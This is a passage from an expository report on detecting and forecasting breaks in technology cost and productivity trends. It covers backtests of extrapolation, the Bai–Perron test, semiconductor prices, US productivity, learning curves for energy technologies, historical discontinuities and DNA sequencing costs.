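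They squared the normalised errors and averaged them across technologies at each horizon. The forecasts overlap heavily, so a forecast for 1990 made in 1980 and one made in 1981 are affected by nearly the same shocks. Thousands of these errors therefore contain much less information than the same number of independent errors would, and ordinary significance tests would overstate the significance of the results.

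To get round this, Farmer and Lafond built thousands of simulated copies of the dataset. Each copy contained 53 artificial series with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, but with no breaks. They ran the same backtest on each copy, and the spread of the results shows what the backtest would produce if the model were true.

With independent yearly shocks, the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones, well outside the simulated range. With θ, the carry-over of one year's shock into the next, set to 0.63, the predicted errors followed the real ones closely from three to 20 years ahead. At one and two years ahead, they were too small but still within the simulated range.

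The errors, pooled across all horizons, also closely followed the predicted Student t distribution. Between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets differed from that distribution more than the real one did, depending on the measure of distance, compared with about 1% or fewer when θ was 0.25. Error bands calculated this way would therefore have been about right across the collection as a whole.

The forecasts had no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but the evidence for this is limited because only 20 of the 53 series are long enough to test a 12-year forecast from a five-change window.

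The θ of 0.63 looks high. Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the forecast errors, whereas direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. By their approximate formula, the higher value raises the expected squared error by about a quarter. Short series give poor estimates of θ, which may fully explain the gap. But occasional changes in drift would also raise the fitted θ, because after a change several yearly figures in a row fall on the same side of the old average, which looks like shocks carrying over. The 0.63 may therefore include the effect of some breaks.

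Lafond and colleagues found a related problem when using Wright's law. The carry-over that best fitted their errors changed with the window length and the longest horizon they included. They took this as a sign that the underlying rates were changing over time or that the model was wrong in some other way.

### What the best window length implies about breaks

Farmer and Lafond repeated the backtest with windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 changes. The longest window should give the most accurate forecasts if drift is constant, and a shorter one should if drift shifts often. Errors fell as the window grew, roughly as the no-break model predicted, and were smallest with 16 changes.

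This result is weaker evidence against breaks than it appears, because a longer window also improves the volatility estimate, which shrinks normalised errors even when the forecasts hardly improve. With independent shocks, moving from four changes to 16 cuts the expected squared normalised error one year ahead by 67%, but cuts the expected squared error of the forecast itself by only 15%. A useful test therefore compares the errors for each window with the level that the no-break model predicts for that window.

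The longer windows are also tested on a different set of technologies. A 16-change window needs at least 18 years of data, which only 20 of the 53 series have. With that window, milk accounts for 44% of the forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

A rough calculation shows how breaks would have affected the errors. Suppose yearly shocks are independent and each technology's drift sometimes jumps, up or down, by an amount equal to the technology's volatility. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile, and the volatility is usually close to the yearly rate of decline. Such a jump would therefore roughly double a typical technology's rate of progress or stop it. The table gives the squared normalised error ten years ahead as a multiple of the no-break prediction.

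| Average time between breaks | Window of 4 changes | Window of 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 50 years | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 years | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Breaks of this size every ten years would have pushed the errors for the longest window to about five times the predicted level, which Farmer and Lafond would almost certainly have noticed. One break a century would have raised the errors by half, which would be hard to see in 20 technologies dominated by milk. The 53 series cover about 1,000 years in total, so one break a century would mean around ten breaks, which is consistent with the several clear breaks they noticed.

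Smaller breaks could be much more common. In this calculation, the extra error depends on the frequency of breaks times the square of their size, so breaks half as large could occur four times as often and add the same error. If technologies sped up or slowed down by 50% every 25 years, the pooled errors would look the same as if their rates of improvement doubled or fell to zero once a century. Most of the series are shorter than 25 years, so many of them would contain no such break.

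Alberth also found that old data remained useful. In some tests, Alberth gave each year's figure 10% or 20% more weight than the one before, so that the fitted curve could follow a changing rate of progress. This reduced the average bias but generally made the errors more scattered. The weighting helped with solar modules, whose costs had begun to fall more slowly with each doubling by 2003, but Alberth could not yet tell whether the slowdown was permanent or temporary.

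A break detector has to identify when a trend broke and how long the new rate lasted. Pooled forecast errors can't show either, because they mix forecasts made just before a break with forecasts made in decades without one.

### Forecasts of solar costs and growth

Several of these studies also published forecasts for solar power. Nagy and colleagues extrapolated Moore's law from data for 1977 to 2009 and forecast that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The ranges show the expected size of the error, so actual costs somewhat outside them would not be surprising.

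Their forecast began with a sudden drop because high material costs had recently raised solar prices above the long-run line, and they assumed that prices would return to it at once. Farmer and Lafond instead started from the last observed price, which was $0.82 per watt for solar modules in 2013. With an average decline of about 10% a year, their method gives a middle forecast of $0.27 for 2024 and $0.15 for 2030, in 2013 dollars.

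Published comparisons of these forecasts with later prices are hard to find, and a single later price would be a weak test anyway. The 95% band around the module forecast for 2024 runs from about $0.06 to $1.28, so it would include even a price unchanged since 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With bands this wide, no single series can show whether the method works, so the backtests pool dozens of technologies.

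Extrapolation did worse at predicting the amount of solar power than its cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They gave no error bands for this projection and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend. By late 2026, solar power was still far short of that share.

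A common remedy is to fit an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling, but this can produce the opposite error. In an Oxford thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that standard fitting methods tend to put the ceiling too low. The bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve. Early data contain little information about the ceiling, so a few slow years can look like the approach to it. Forecasts made this way therefore tend to predict a slowdown too early.

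The thesis corrects this bias with simulated data and uses 120 past cases of technology growth to limit which curves are plausible for a new technology. Tankwa (2026) cautions in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* that even well-fitted S-curves describe regularities in past data and are not universal laws.

Wagenvoort forecast that solar power would generate a median of roughly 80 petawatt-hours a year in 2050, with a 90% range from 13 to 470. That median is about as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the same project, gives a median of about 85 but a narrower range, from 18 to 290. The upper limits differ by more than twice the median, so they depend heavily on details of the method.

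## Breaks found in computing costs, chip prices and US productivity

One of the longest records used to date trend breaks is in economist William Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which follows the cost of computation from manual arithmetic to the computers of the 2000s. Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical calculators. Computing performance has risen by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since manual calculation. If nearly all of that gain came after 1940, performance grew by roughly 50% to 60% a year for more than six decades.

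A break that large and lasting is visible on any chart. When the rate of progress in a noisy series doubles for a few years, it is much harder to tell whether the trend has broken, and economists have developed formal tests for such cases.

### How the Bai–Perron test works

The usual way to detect trend breaks is with a procedure that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998. It divides a series of yearly or quarterly changes into stretches, averages each one, and checks whether the averages differ by more than noise would explain.

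The invented series from the first section is short enough to work through by hand. Its nine yearly gains average 1.13 doublings, and their squared distances from that average add up to 1.56. The estimated break date is the one that reduces this sum the most, among dates that leave at least two gains on each side. A break at year 7 gives averages of 1.0 before and 1.4 after, and reduces the sum to 1.24. The next best date only reduces it to 1.38, so the estimate is year 7.

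The next step is to ask whether that reduction is large enough to justify a break. The test statistic compares the reduction with the noise that remains:

F = (1.56 − 1.24) / (1.24 / 7) = 1.8

Even if year 7 had been chosen in advance, F would have to exceed 5.6 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test does not support a break here. The threshold is higher when the date is found by searching. In long series, searching raises the 5% threshold for F from 3.84 to about 8, equivalent to a rise in the t-ratio from about 2.0 to 2.8.

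To find several breaks, the procedure tries every set of dates. A series of 71 quarterly changes has almost 2,500 possible pairs of break dates, which a computer can check quickly. To decide how many breaks to keep, the analyst tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when an extra break no longer reduces the squared errors by enough.

The last step is to put an interval around each break date. If the noise is the same before and after the break, the 95% interval extends about 11 × (K/δ)² periods either way, where K is the volatility and δ is the change in slope. For a doubling of the rate in Farmer and Lafond's DRAM data, that is about eight years either way, so an analyst could be sure that the rate had changed without knowing the decade in which it changed.

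The test also detects recent breaks late, because the analyst must set a minimum share of the data that lies on each side of a break. Suppose a quarterly series starts in 1987 and breaks at the end of 2001. If the minimum is 15%, the test can't consider that date until the third quarter of 2004. With a minimum of 25%, the test can't do so until the end of 2006.

### Chip prices sped up in 1994–95 and slowed in 2001

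Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, ran what they believed was the first formal break test on chip prices. They used quarterly prices for microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, from 1987 to 2004, as well as quarterly DRAM prices and a yearly price index for all semiconductors, both from 1975 to 2004. All three series were adjusted for quality, so doubling a chip's capability at the same price counts as a price cut.

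They tested yearly or quarterly changes instead of fitting a line to price levels, because they couldn't reject the random walk for any of the series. For each possible break date k they estimated

Δy(t) = α₀ + α₁I(t) + α₂Δy(t−1) + ε(t)

where Δy is the change in the logarithm of the price and I(t) is 0 up to date k and 1 after it. The coefficient α₁ measures the change in the rate of decline, and α₂ allows one period's luck to carry into the next.

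For processors, the test found a break in the second quarter of 1994, with a statistic of 40.3 against a 5% threshold of 8.0. A second break, in the last quarter of 2001, was also significant at the 5% level. For DRAM, the first break was in the last quarter of 1995, with a statistic of 8.6, just above the threshold. Its second break, also at the end of 2001, was significant only at the 10% level. The index of all semiconductors had one break, in 1995, significant only at the 10% level.

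The table gives the average yearly fall in price.

| Prices | Before 1994 | 1994–2001 | 2001–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors (from 1988) | 30% | 63% | 41% |
| DRAM (from 1975) | 28% | 48% | 11% |
| All semiconductors (from 1975) | 23% | 47% | 28% |

At the old rate, the quality-adjusted price of a processor halved about every 23 months. It halved about every eight months during the fast period and about every 16 months after 2001. The acceleration lasted about seven years in processors and six in DRAM.

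DRAM prices fell very unevenly around their average rate for the fast period. They collapsed between late 1995 and mid-1998, after manufacturers greatly expanded capacity, and then barely moved until late 2000. These swings probably explain why the DRAM test was less decisive even though the series was longer.

Anyone who had adopted the new trend in 2001 would have made poor forecasts. A processor costing $100 that year would have cost about $5 by 2004 if prices had kept falling by 63% a year. At the actual rate it cost about $21, four times the forecast. The old 30% rate would have given a forecast of $34, and the average rate from 1988 to 2001 would have given $12. Both are proportionally much closer to $21. For DRAM, the fast trend would have given a forecast of about a fifth of the true price, and the pre-1994 trend would have given about half.

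The formal test came too late to help with either decision. Aizcorbe and colleagues wrote their first draft in July 2003, more than a year after the fast period ended.

### Faster technology or thinner profit margins

Economists disagreed about why chip prices had fallen so fast. Dale Jorgenson argued in 2001 that technological progress had sped up, because the industry had moved from three-year to two-year cycles. A cycle is the time it takes to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, which roughly halves the area of each component. Aizcorbe (2005), in *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, attributed at least part of the acceleration to stronger competition between Intel and its main rival, AMD. Competition can push prices down by shrinking markups, the ratio of price to cost, even if technology advances no faster than before.

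Aizcorbe and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a simple identity:

price per transistor = (price ÷ cost) × (cost per transistor)

They calculated markups for processors from Intel's accounts, and for DRAM from those of Micron, the largest US maker. A company that keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, for example, has a markup of 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43. Whatever the identity left unexplained went into a residual, which combines measurement error with improvements other than extra transistors.

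The table splits the change in the yearly rate of price change at each break into parts, in percentage points. A negative number means prices fell faster. The parts don't add up exactly because markups and costs interact.

| | DRAM, 1995 | DRAM, 2001 | Processors, 1994 | Processors, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | −39 | +43 | −33 | +23 |
| Markup | −29 | +26 | −8 | +17 |
| Cost per transistor | −21 | +20 | −3 | +9 |
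| Residual | +1 | +6 | −25 | +2 |

Markups were the largest part of both DRAM breaks. In processors, most of the 1994 acceleration was in the residual, which Aizcorbe and colleagues interpret mainly as better chip design, such as fast on-chip memory, and partly as buyers' greater willingness to pay for speed once the internet had spread. That interpretation is plausible, but a residual can't confirm it. The split for 2001 is sensitive to the break date chosen. Moving the boundary between the fast and slow periods from 2001 to 2000 reduced the markup's contribution for processors from 17 points to 5.

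They therefore looked at the technology directly, using the dates when manufacturers first produced chips with each smaller feature size. The time between successive sizes averaged three years from 1969 to 1993 and two years from 1993 to 2005, and it did not lengthen again after 2001. Intel's production cost per transistor for its leading chips fell steadily from 1995 to 2005, by about 35% a year. In the published version, Aizcorbe and colleagues (2008) concluded that the mid-1990s price break probably did reflect faster technological progress, though the speed-up was smaller than prices alone would suggest, and that the 2001 break did not reflect slower progress.

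Even the date of the technological change was uncertain. The industry's official roadmap originally dated the move to two-year cycles to the mid-1990s, but the 2005 edition changed the date to 1998, about three years after prices began to fall faster.

According to Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, two-year cycles of miniaturisation continued until 2014, 13 years after the fall in chip prices slowed. A forecaster who took the 2001 price break as a sign of slower miniaturisation would have been wrong for that whole period. It would also have been a mistake to expect prices to keep falling at their late-1990s rate because miniaturisation was still fast.

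### The disputed slowdown after the mid-2000s

Official US figures later showed a much larger slowdown. The government's producer price index for microprocessors fell by about 49% a year from 1999 to 2004, by 11% a year from 2007 to 2011, and by 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015. Flamm considers most of this slowdown real. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2015) attributes much of it to the way the index is built. Its own index fell by 43% a year from 2008 to 2013, while the official one fell by 8% a year.

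The official index apparently uses the matched-model method, which compares the price of the same chip at successive dates. This works if a company cuts the price of an old chip when a better one comes out, since the cut then reflects the improvement. Byrne and colleagues found that over the 2000s Intel's list prices came to change much less over a chip's life. If an old chip stays at $300 and a new one with twice the performance also sells for $300, buyers get twice as much for their money, but the matched-model index records no change.

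Their alternative is a hedonic index, which uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality and then measures how the price of a given quality changes over time. They measured quality by scores on a standard performance test. They included only recently released chips because they assumed that Intel sold new chips at close to list price and gave large, unpublished discounts on old ones. On this index, prices fell as fast in 2008–2012 as in 2000–2008, so the break disappears.

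Flamm also built a hedonic index, but used all of Intel's desktop chips and measured quality by their technical characteristics. The index fell by 37% a year from 2006 to 2009 and by only 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. A slowdown can therefore remain after adjusting prices for quality, depending on which chips the index includes and how it defines quality.

Flamm also tested the assumption about hidden discounts. If Intel had begun to discount old chips heavily after 2006, shops should have started selling them further below list price. In 1,580 monthly observations on 163 processors, retail prices fell relative to list prices by a little over half a percent a month as a chip aged, but no faster after 2006 than before. This evidence is useful but indirect, because Intel might have given discounts to large computer makers rather than to shops. The data also end in January 2011, before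 the official index had almost stopped falling.

Flamm found that the performance of Intel's desktop processors on standard tests improved by 58% to 64% a year from 1995 to 2000, but by only 17% to 25% a year from 2005 to 2016. If each new chip had launched at its predecessor's price, the later range would imply that the price of a given level of performance fell by about 15% to 20% a year, well above the official rate and well below 43%. But these tests run one task at a time, so they capture little of the benefit of the extra processing cores that Intel was adding to its chips.

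Other products support the case for a slowdown. A Bank of Japan index of memory chip prices fell by 29% a year from 2005 to 2011 and by 14% a year over the next five years. But markups may again explain part of the change, since three companies made 80% to 90% of the world's DRAM by 2011.

Intel's cost figures are of little help because the company published two incompatible versions. In 2012 it told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by 28% to 30% a year between 2004 and 2007 and by about 18% a year after that. In 2015 it reported declines of only 16% to 18% a year for 2004 to 2007, then 13% to 14% until 2012, and then 19% with its newest generation of chips. The revision removed most of the slowdown after 2007. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from counting the transistors on actual chips to using a theoretical measure of density.

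### How long economists took to notice faster US productivity growth

The chip boom coincided with an acceleration in US labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Productivity grew by about 3% a year until 1973, about 1.5% a year until the mid-1990s, and then about 3% again. Economists publish estimates of its long-run growth every year, so there is a dated record of what they believed.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004; published in a journal in 2007) collects these estimates from the Congressional Budget Office, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers and the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The table gives them in percent a year, as published at the start of each year.

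| Source | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Professional forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Most of the adjustment came in 2000, about five years after the acceleration began. The professional forecasters had reached their highest estimate of the decade by 2004, when the faster growth ended. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) puts business-sector growth at 3.22% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.33% a year from 2004 to 2015. Economists therefore recognised the faster growth for only the last four of its roughly nine years.

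Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces these estimates well. Each year, the forecaster moves the old estimate g a fixed fraction λ of the way towards the latest growth figure:

new g = old g + λ × (latest growth − old g)

With λ at its main value of 0.115, one year of growth two percentage points above the estimate raises the estimate by only 0.23 points. After a permanent change in growth, the estimate moves halfway to the new rate in about six years and two-thirds of the way in nine. Updating this slowly is reasonable because the standard deviation of annual productivity growth is about as large as the whole shift of the 1990s.

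The formula used for DRAM costs gives a similar delay. If growth shifts by one standard deviation after 22 slow years, the expected t-ratio reaches 2 after about five years. If the break date is found by searching, the t-ratio must reach 2.8, which takes about 13 years. A forecaster who waited for a t-ratio of 2.8 would typically have confirmed the acceleration after it had ended.

Poor data added to the delay. The official estimate of productivity growth in 1996 was 0.7% in January 1997 and 2.5% two years later. Edge and colleagues conclude that the data available through 1998 showed no acceleration, and that a major revision of the national accounts in late 1999 caused much of the jump in estimates. With the revised figures, the estimate from their updating rule rises steadily through the late 1990s, without the dip and jump in economists' estimates at the time. But better data would not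 have removed the delay. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) found that revisions to past data change estimates of the US productivity trend, but that data on growth in later years change them more.

Kahn and Rich (2007), in *Tracking the new economy*, argued that a better method could have found the shift sooner. They modelled productivity as switching between a fast regime and a slow one, and estimated the probability of being in each. They also used data on wages and consumption, because economic theory implies that both follow the same long-run trend as productivity. They dated the return to fast growth to 1997 and calculated that the model would have signalled it by 1999, about six quarters later. An earlier version, Kahn and Rich (2003), found that productivity data alone could not have established the switch.

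The economists who ran this backtest already knew that growth had sped up, and could choose the model and its extra variables accordingly. The slowdown of 2004 was a fairer test. In the third quarter of 2005, the model began to signal a return to slow growth. By November 2006, revisions had raised the wage figures, and Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, called the signal a "false alarm" and put the probability of slow growth below 5%. Slow growth had in fact begun about two years earlier.

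In mid-2007 the model's result switched to slow growth, again mainly because of data revisions, and it dated the slowdown to 2004. The result became less certain after a burst of growth in 2009, and by June 2011 the probability of slow growth was only about 40%. Revisions that August raised it to 90%, according to *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011). The model therefore took about three years to detect the slowdown and seven to confirm it. *Tracking the Slowdown in Long-Run GDP Growth* (Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, 2017) reports that its own model detects such shifts promptly and reliably in real-time data, but this test, too, was on a slowdown that had already happened.

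Slow recognition mattered less after the 1973 break, because the new rate lasted more than 20 years. The Council of Economic Advisers cut its estimate of trend growth from 2.8% in 1971 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The full adjustment took six years, but the new estimate then stayed roughly right until the mid-1990s. Households and businesses may have taken far longer to adjust. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) used a business-cycle model to infer their beliefs from their behavior, and found that they did not adjust to the early-1970s slowdown until the early to mid-2000s.

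## How often breaks occurred in other technologies, and how often they lasted

Economists studied chip prices and US productivity because both had visibly changed pace, so neither case can show how common breaks are. Other researchers have looked for breaks in wider groups of technologies, but mostly in ones where they had reason to expect a break.

### Bends in the costs of energy technologies

In *Non-constant learning rates in retrospective experience curve analyses*, Wei, Smith and Sohn (2017) fitted experience curves to six energy technologies, including fluorescent lamps, fuel cells and home solar systems. They used several connected lines instead of one for each curve, so that the learning rate (the percentage fall in cost with each doubling of production) could change. The learning rate rose at some point in five of the six technologies. They linked all five increases, at least in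 part, to deployment programmes such as efficiency standards and incentives for buyers.

The 2015 laboratory report of the same study, *Non-Constant Learning Rates in Retrospective Experience Curve Analyses*, had found five such bends among eight technologies. The share later rose from 63% to 83% because fewer technologies were counted, while the number of bends stayed at five.

The team's method also makes bends easy to find. Smith, Wei and Sohn (2015), in *Retrospective North American CFL Experience Curve Analysis and Correlation to Deployment Programs*, describe how they applied it to compact fluorescent lamps. They fitted

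log price = β₀ + β₁X + β₂(X − C)₊

where X is the logarithm of cumulative production, C is the break point, and the last term is zero until X reaches C. They tried a range of values for C and kept the best-fitting one that gave a significant change in slope. To choose the number of breaks they used the Akaike criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The penalty covered each extra slope but apparently not the freedom to choose where the bend came.

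In a long series with independent noise and no break, an analyst who tries every date except those in the first and last 15% will find one that passes an ordinary 5% significance test about 40% of the time. Half of these false breaks would be accelerations, so each technology would have about a 20% chance of showing one. At that rate, five or more of eight technologies would show a false acceleration only about 1% of the time, so searching alone is a poor explanation for the result.

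But the team fitted lines to price levels rather than yearly changes. If prices follow a random walk, a bent line will usually appear to fit much better than a straight one. In the extreme case, every curve would appear to bend, with faster and slower decline equally likely. At least five of eight curves would then bend towards faster decline 36% of the time, and at least five of six would 11% of the time. The count is therefore weak evidence about how common real breaks are.

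### What happened to the price of compact fluorescent lamps

In North America, the learning rate for compact fluorescent lamps was 22% until 1998 and 79% from 1998 to 2005. Prices then stopped falling and had not resumed their decline by 2007, when the data end. In the global data, the learning rate rose from 21% to 51% in 1998. *A retrospective analysis of compact fluorescent lamp experience curves* (2016), the journal version, reports nearly the same figures.

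For the global data, models with one break and two breaks fitted almost equally well, with Akaike scores of −89.4 and −89.0 respectively (lower is better). In the one-break model, the price continues to halve with every doubling of production, whereas in the two-break model the rapid fall ended in 2005. Smith and colleagues point out that the choice of model hardly matters for describing the past but has an enormous effect on forecasts.

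The 1998 break also falls close to changes in the data sources. The North American sales figures come from one source up to 1997 and another from 2000, with interpolated values in between. One of the global sources switched in 1997 from recorded sales to estimates based on Chinese production. If the newer figures understate sales growth, they exaggerate the learning rate. The break may still be real, but joining the sources could account for part of its size.

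Its cause is also hard to establish. Smith and colleagues list a government purchasing programme from 1998 to 2000, new efficiency standards in 1999, 2001, 2003 and 2005, an electricity crisis in 2001, and a surge of Chinese imports that began the same year. With so many events, almost any break date would have been close to one of them, and the 2005 standard came in the year prices stopped falling.

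Comparing periods with and without a policy is a better test. *A retrospective investigation of energy efficiency standards* (Van Buskirk, 2014) did this for home appliances and found that quality-adjusted prices kept falling or fell faster under efficiency standards. This is good evidence that standards don't make appliances more expensive in the long run, but weaker evidence that they cause breaks, since a price that kept falling at the same rate had no break.

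### Wind and solar power, and a wider comparison

Bolinger, Wiser and O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *New study refocuses learning curve analysis on LCOE*, looked for breaks in the levelised cost (the average cost of each unit of electricity over a plant's life) of US wind and solar power. After removing the effects of outside influences such as interest rates, exchange rates and steel prices, they found that the cost of wind power rose with added capacity from about 2006 to 2010, then fell quickly until 2020. Solar power had one break, in about 2014, after which its cost fell faster. The learning rate was 40% to 45% in both periods of fast decline.

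Bolinger and colleagues were unsure how long the fast phases would last, so they instead based their forecasts on the average rates for the whole record, which were 15% for wind and 24% for solar. After two more doublings of capacity, wind power would cost 72% as much as before at the average rate, but about a third as much at the fast rate.

They had good reasons for caution. Part of wind's fast phase may have been a correction after costs rose in 2006–2010, and supply problems were pushing up the costs of both technologies in 2021 and 2022. The levelised cost of large US solar plants rose by 13% in 2024, according to PVTIME's *US Utility-Scale Solar Hits 30GW in 2024* (2025). That rise may partly reflect interest rates and other outside influences, so we can't tell from it whether the underlying learning rate fell.

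In a more systematic study, *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues applied the same break detector to many technologies and compared the results with randomly placed breaks. They also compared rates of progress between stages of each technology's growth. When a technology moved from its early stage to rapid growth, its learning rate rose in 35 of 49 cases (71%), but its yearly rate of cost reduction rose in only 25 of 51 (49%).

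The two figures can differ because doublings of production may start to take longer. The 49% is the relevant figure for extrapolating cost over time, and it means accelerations were about as common as slowdowns. Some technologies appear several times with data from different countries, so these cases are not fully independent. The comparison between growth stages doesn't measure how long each new rate lasted.

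### Jumps worth decades of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in technology records. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know whether AI progress might jump too. It measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

jump = (gain since the last record ÷ old yearly gain) − years since the last record

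Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, the researchers made the same comparison with percentage growth. They called a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least 100 years large.

The 38 trends studied contained 88 substantial jumps, of which 39 were large. Only 20 of the 88 were judged robust, meaning that they departed clearly from a well-established trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and nuclear weapons.

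Large jumps can be small in absolute terms if earlier progress was slow. In 1876 Rouen Cathedral became the tallest standing structure, beating the previous one by about four metres. Because the record had barely risen since the pyramids, this counted as a large jump, though not a robust one.

The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes had grown exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they had followed a hyperbola, a curve that bends upward ever more steeply. In an independent check, *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere found the same problem with a jump in 1931, which was 11 years under one model and 40.5 years under another.

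Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers were looking for jumps, so this isn't a base rate. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected around 90 suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching Google for images of abrupt graphs. They regard the results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Many of the trends also cover centuries or millennia, and on average a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years.

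The Performance Curve Database has roughly the opposite bias, towards products with steadily falling costs. Koh and Magee (2008), quoted in Nintil's *No great technological stagnation*, tracked the performance of energy and information technologies and found progress so steady over many decades that they doubted the idea of distinct technological revolutions. The frequency of breaks among technologies in general probably lies between these two pictures, but the range is wide.

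### Jumps that came with a new rate of progress

After a jump, a forecaster needs to know whether progress will return to its old rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends. In 14 of those 15 trends, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace suggested that a jump might therefore be a sign of more fast progress to come, but warned that this quick observation needed checking.

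The link between jumps and faster trends is partly a product of the method. The record temperature at which a material can carry electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. One year at the new rate equals 14 years at the old one, so it would count as a 13-year jump even if only the slope had changed. The researchers generally recognised a faster trend only at its third point, so its first points could be counted as jumps.

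Some of the new rates lasted far longer than others. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, in data that run to 1800. Superconductors improved quickly for about six years, and then the record at normal pressure barely moved for decades.

Jet cars sped up growth in the land speed record only briefly. AI Impacts found that the record went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour a year to gaining 164. A jet car reached about 600 miles per hour in November 1965, but 32 years later the record was only 763, an average gain of about five miles per hour a year.

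### Solar module prices stalled, then collapsed

Solar module prices had two breaks in the 2000s. After decades of decline, they stayed at roughly $4 a watt from 2004 to 2008, in 2013 dollars. Manufacturers needed more purified silicon than suppliers could make, and its price on the open market rose from around $30 a kilogram to more than $400. Silicon producers then opened new plants, just as the financial crisis and a cut in Spanish subsidies weakened demand. Module prices fell by about 27% a year from 2008, reaching $0.82 a watt in 2013.

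A forecaster in 2008 who expected the stall to continue would have predicted a 2013 price almost five times too high. Applying the old 10% annual decline to the 2008 price would have given about $2.36, nearly three times too high. The best simple forecast would have ignored the stall and extended the old trend from 2004, giving about $1.55, which was still almost double the actual price.

The material shortage was a good reason to expect some recovery, as Nagy and colleagues did, but it was much harder to foresee that prices would fall well below the old trend. Like the stall, the fast decline did not last, and prices fell more slowly after about 2012.

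### DNA sequencing became a thousand times cheaper in four years

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has published the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds. The cost fell quickly until 2007 and then far more quickly, as the centres switched from machines that read DNA fragments in small batches to machines that read millions at once.

| Date | Cost per genome | Average yearly fall since the previous date |
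|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | – |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | 82% |
| October 2015 | $1,250 | 37% |
| May 2022 | $525 | 12% |

This break was obvious without a statistical test, and its cause was known, but it was hard to forecast what would happen next. If the fast rate had continued after October 2011, a genome would have cost about $8 four years later, roughly 1/150 of the actual cost. Applying the old 35% rate to the 2011 cost would have given about $1,400, which is very close to the actual cost. By then, the four fast years looked like one large level shift. The old rate later proved too optimistic as well, since it would have brought the cost down to about $85 by 2022.

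The size of the break depends on whether cost is measured per letter read or per genome. The new machines read shorter fragments, which are harder to assemble, so the institute assumed that the machines had to read each part of the genome about 30 times instead of six. The cost per letter therefore fell by a factor about five times as large as the cost per genome did.

### An illustrative tally

The table lists dated breaks in chip prices and in the cases above. The learning rates for lamps, ballasts (the parts that control a lamp's current) and wind power are per doubling of production, while the other rates are per year.

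| Break | Change in cost decline | Likely cause | Years the new rate lasted | Later revision or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic ballasts, 1992 | Faster | Partly deployment programmes | At least 13 | – |
| Processors, 1994 | Faster | Better design, more competition | 7 | Industry moved the start of faster miniaturisation to 1998 |
| DRAM, 1995 | Faster | Lower markups, cheaper production | 6 | Test only just significant |
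| Lamps in North America, 1998 | Faster | Standards, new designs, imports | 7 | Sales data change source near the break |
| Processors, 2001 | Slower | Mostly markups | At least 3 | Indexes disagree about later years |
| Solar modules, 2004 | Stalled | Silicon shortage | 4 | – |
| US wind power, 2006 | Cost rose | Unclear | 4 | – |
| DNA sequencing, 2007 | Faster | New machines | 4 | Assumed number of readings changed |
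| Solar modules, 2008 | Faster | End of silicon shortage | 4 | – |
| US wind power, 2010 | Faster | Partly a correction | At least 10 | Costs under pressure in 2021–22 |

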